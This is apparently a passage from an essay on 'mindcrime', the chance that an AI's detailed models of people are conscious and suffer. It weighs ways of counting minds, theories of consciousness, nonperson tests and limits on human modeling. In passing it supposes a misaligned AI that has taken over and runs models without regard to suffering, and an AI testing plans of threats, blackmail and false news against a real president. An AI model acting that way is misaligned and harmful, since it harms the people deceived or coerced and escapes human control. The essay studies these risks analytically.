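| Eight billion people for one year | 8 billion years | 80,000 years |

Emulating everyone for a year would produce about 70,000 times as much simulated time as the billion runs, but the planetary computer could do it in 25 billionths of a second. Even a one in 70,000 chance that a victorious AI would do this once adds as much expected simulated time as the billion runs. The total could therefore depend mostly on whether the AI finds any use for detailed models after it has won.

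### Counting the minds

If the models are conscious, the billion runs could count as a thousand minds (one per person), a billion (one per run), or about 1,500 (the number of 75-year lifetimes in 114,000 years). Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) finds a similar divergence for AI systems that people may build by 2050. Some of the most numerous kinds would run only briefly or occasionally. The projections change greatly when Shiller multiplies the number of systems of each kind by their hours of activity and by a score for how mind-like they are.

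The right measure depends on the kind of harm. If the harm is suffering, the measure is how many hours of it there are and how bad they are. If ending a run kills somebody, as Yudkowsky fears, the number of runs matters, and a billion one-hour runs are far worse than a few long ones. Storing the models instead of deleting them might avoid the killing but not the suffering.

Some runs might be exact repeats. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. Bostrom defends a similar claim about brains in *Quantity of experience*, arguing that if two identical brains had only one experience between them, copying a brain in severe pain would do no harm. He also describes borderline cases in which unreliable or partly parallel hardware produces a fractional number of experiences.

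Digital twins are even harder to count. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) notes that the philosopher David Chalmers has asked how many subjects a single AI system supports. The candidates include the model itself, each piece of hardware running it, and each conversation. A billion predictions from one language model might involve a billion subjects, one, or none.

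### Accurate models that feel nothing

According to Premise 7, detail is a guide to consciousness, but theories of consciousness differ on which details matter. Under some of them, a system that predicts a person perfectly could feel nothing.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use a tiny machine to show how identical behavior can come from different workings. The machine stores two bits, x and y, and receives an input bit, u, at each step. It outputs x and updates both bits by the rule

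x′ = y,  y′ = x ⊕ u,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. An engineer could build it as a loop that keeps overwriting the same two memory cells, as a long chain of parts that each work once, or as a table listing the right output for every possible series of inputs. All three designs give the same outputs, at least up to the length of the chain.

The loop, the chain and the table respond differently to tampering. Holding y at 1 in the loop requires changing one memory cell, which affects everything that follows. In the chain, it requires changing a different part at every step. The table has no part that corresponds to y. If consciousness requires a lasting internal loop, as some theories hold, then a mind built like the chain or the table would not be conscious, even if it behaved exactly like a conscious one.

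No AI could store such a table for a whole person, since a hundred yes-or-no inputs already require about 10³⁰ entries. But the note "accepts only B" in the negotiator example is in effect a one-entry table that predicts the decision perfectly, and nobody would think it feels anything.

Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how much the physical parts of a system affect one another as an integrated whole, whatever program the system runs. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch argue in *Consciousness* (2014) that even a simulation of every synapse in a brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. They suspect that the computer's physical circuits would form many tiny systems, each with very little consciousness.

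*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) presents three small circuits that count coins identically but have different causal structures. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a similar result for a standard computer that simulates a simple integrated system. If IIT is right, an AI could emulate everyone on ordinary chips without mindcrime, though this might not hold for chips wired more like a brain.

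Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it allows a system to be highly or barely conscious regardless of its psychology. They think a good theory should help explain why people talk about consciousness. Kanai and Ma claim only that if consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organization, then a simulation that physically reproduces this organization is conscious too, but if it depends on biological chemistry, a digital simulation may not be.

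### Rough models that feel something

Kanai and Ma also consider imperfect copies. Suppose that small changes in a brain's organization make only small differences to its consciousness. If a copy's organization is within a distance ε of the original's, then its consciousness differs from the original's by less than Lε, where L measures how sensitive consciousness is to such changes. This bound is informative for models that closely resemble a brain, but for a causal model of a president, ε is large, so the bound is consistent with the model having a lot of consciousness or none.

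Yudkowsky asks whether a human mind is the simplest mind that can be sentient. If it isn't, a young AI might create a sentient model of its programmers long before it could emulate anybody. Similarly, the forum post *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* argues that some mental models of fictional characters are detailed enough to be conscious and to matter morally. A novelist may think about a character's personality, beliefs and emotions, ask what that person would do, and let the answer come to mind. But the novelist's own brain does the imagining, so any feelings involved might be the novelist's.

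Language models raise a different problem for premise 7. Chandaria and colleagues sort theories of consciousness by the level of description that is critical in each, from outward behavior to a living body in its environment. Their illustrative assessments of current language models run from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending partly on which level someone thinks is critical. They stress that this range shows how much the answer depends on assumptions and is not an established range of probabilities.

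If language models are conscious, the amount of detail about a person may make little difference to how conscious the model of that person is. The same network processes a two-line profile of a farmer and a two-hour interview with a president, so the farmer's crude digital twin might be about as conscious as the president's detailed one. An AI that saved computation by replacing emulations with digital twins would then have more conscious models than premise 7 suggests.

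### Whether the models would suffer, and who would care

A conscious model would not necessarily suffer. Arbital mentions that parts of an AI's own machinery might be conscious but have nothing like pleasure or pain. This is less likely for models of people, because fear and grief affect what people decide, and an accurate model has to represent them somehow. The plans an AI tests during a contest might also include threats, blackmail and false news of disasters. The real president would face only the plans the AI chose, while the models would face all 10,000, including any the AI rejected because a model of the president reacted so badly.

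An AI that cared about this suffering would refine a model only if

V₁ − V₀ > λC + μH,

where H is the number of hours of suffering and μ is how much the AI minds each hour. In the negotiator example, improving the model from 70% to 80% accuracy was worthwhile only if the stakes, S, exceeded 50. The improvement gains the AI 0.1S, so 100 hours of suffering, each counted as a loss of one unit, would raise that threshold to 1,050.

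Even this AI would build a detailed model of a head of state whose answer was worth 10,000 units. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that harming digital minds may be less excusable than harming humans or animals, because it may be easier to design digital minds that achieve important goals without suffering. Such a design may not work for prediction, because a model of a frightened president might predict badly without the fear.

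A misaligned AI may not care about suffering. If so, μ is zero and only the price of compute limits the detail of its models. For an AI that does care, the price of compute might fall after a takeover without μ falling too, so suffering could become almost the only reason not to run a detailed model.

### A test for computations that are not people

To avoid mindcrime, an AI would still need a way to tell which models were safe to run. In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a "nonperson predicate", a test that returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It could return "don't know" for a pocket calculator, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for a person. Several such tests could be used together, since a model cleared by any one of them would be safe to run. Yudkowsky hoped that quick tests would clear most models, but admitted he had no nontrivial test.

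A test that always returns "don't know" would never wrongly clear a conscious program, but it would be useless. A useful test has to clear programs complex enough to predict people, which requires knowing something that every conscious system must have, and theories of consciousness differ on what that is. A test could clear any program without a lasting internal loop, including the chain version of a mind, but only someone who thinks consciousness requires such a loop would trust the result.

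Arbital describes other difficulties. The test can't approve a class of programs if the class can perform any computation. Even gravity simulations would be unsafe to approve as a class, because an enormous system of orbiting bodies could encode a computer that encodes a person. An AI searching for accurate models would also tend to find the test's gaps. If the test blocks the best model of the president, the next best might be the same model in a form the test doesn't detect.

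The test must also avoid creating people itself. If the test involves running a program and asking whether it feels conscious, any person inside already exists by the time the program answers. A commenter adds that a more indirect analysis could create a person by accident, and that running the test on itself doesn't help, because that check might create one too.

Asking an AI to define personhood has the same problem, since it might simulate people thinking about consciousness to find out what they would conclude. In the comments on Arbital's article, Christiano replies that even a primitive understanding of people's views would let an AI avoid the worst cases. The AI could treat any computation it runs to predict a person as suspect, and ask humans about borderline cases. Yudkowsky doubts that an AI could learn to apply human judgments to computer programs without simulating people first.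 Language models can now discuss what people would object to without emulating anyone's brain, which supports Christiano's view unless the models are themselves conscious.

### AI that avoids modeling minds

Developers could also try to build an AI that never models minds in detail. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI limited to an approved class of simple models of humans and other minds. It could still understand physical objects and technology extremely well, and it would probably be worse at manipulating its programmers.

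To enforce the limit, developers would have to notice whenever the AI modeled a person, which can happen in unexpected situations. Arbital's mindcrime article gives the example of reading toaster oven directions, which involves working out what the writer meant. Human monitors who had to approve each new subject would face 86,400 requests a day if the AI raised one every second.

The limit would also make it harder to teach the AI what people want. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant explain that much AI safety research relies on models of humans to convey human preferences. They give reasons to be cautious about designs that use these models, but an AI without them would need another way to learn those preferences.

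A commenter on Arbital would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of ability for safety. The commenter also argues that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble anyway. The loss would be most serious in negotiations, which, unlike poker, have no safe default strategy.
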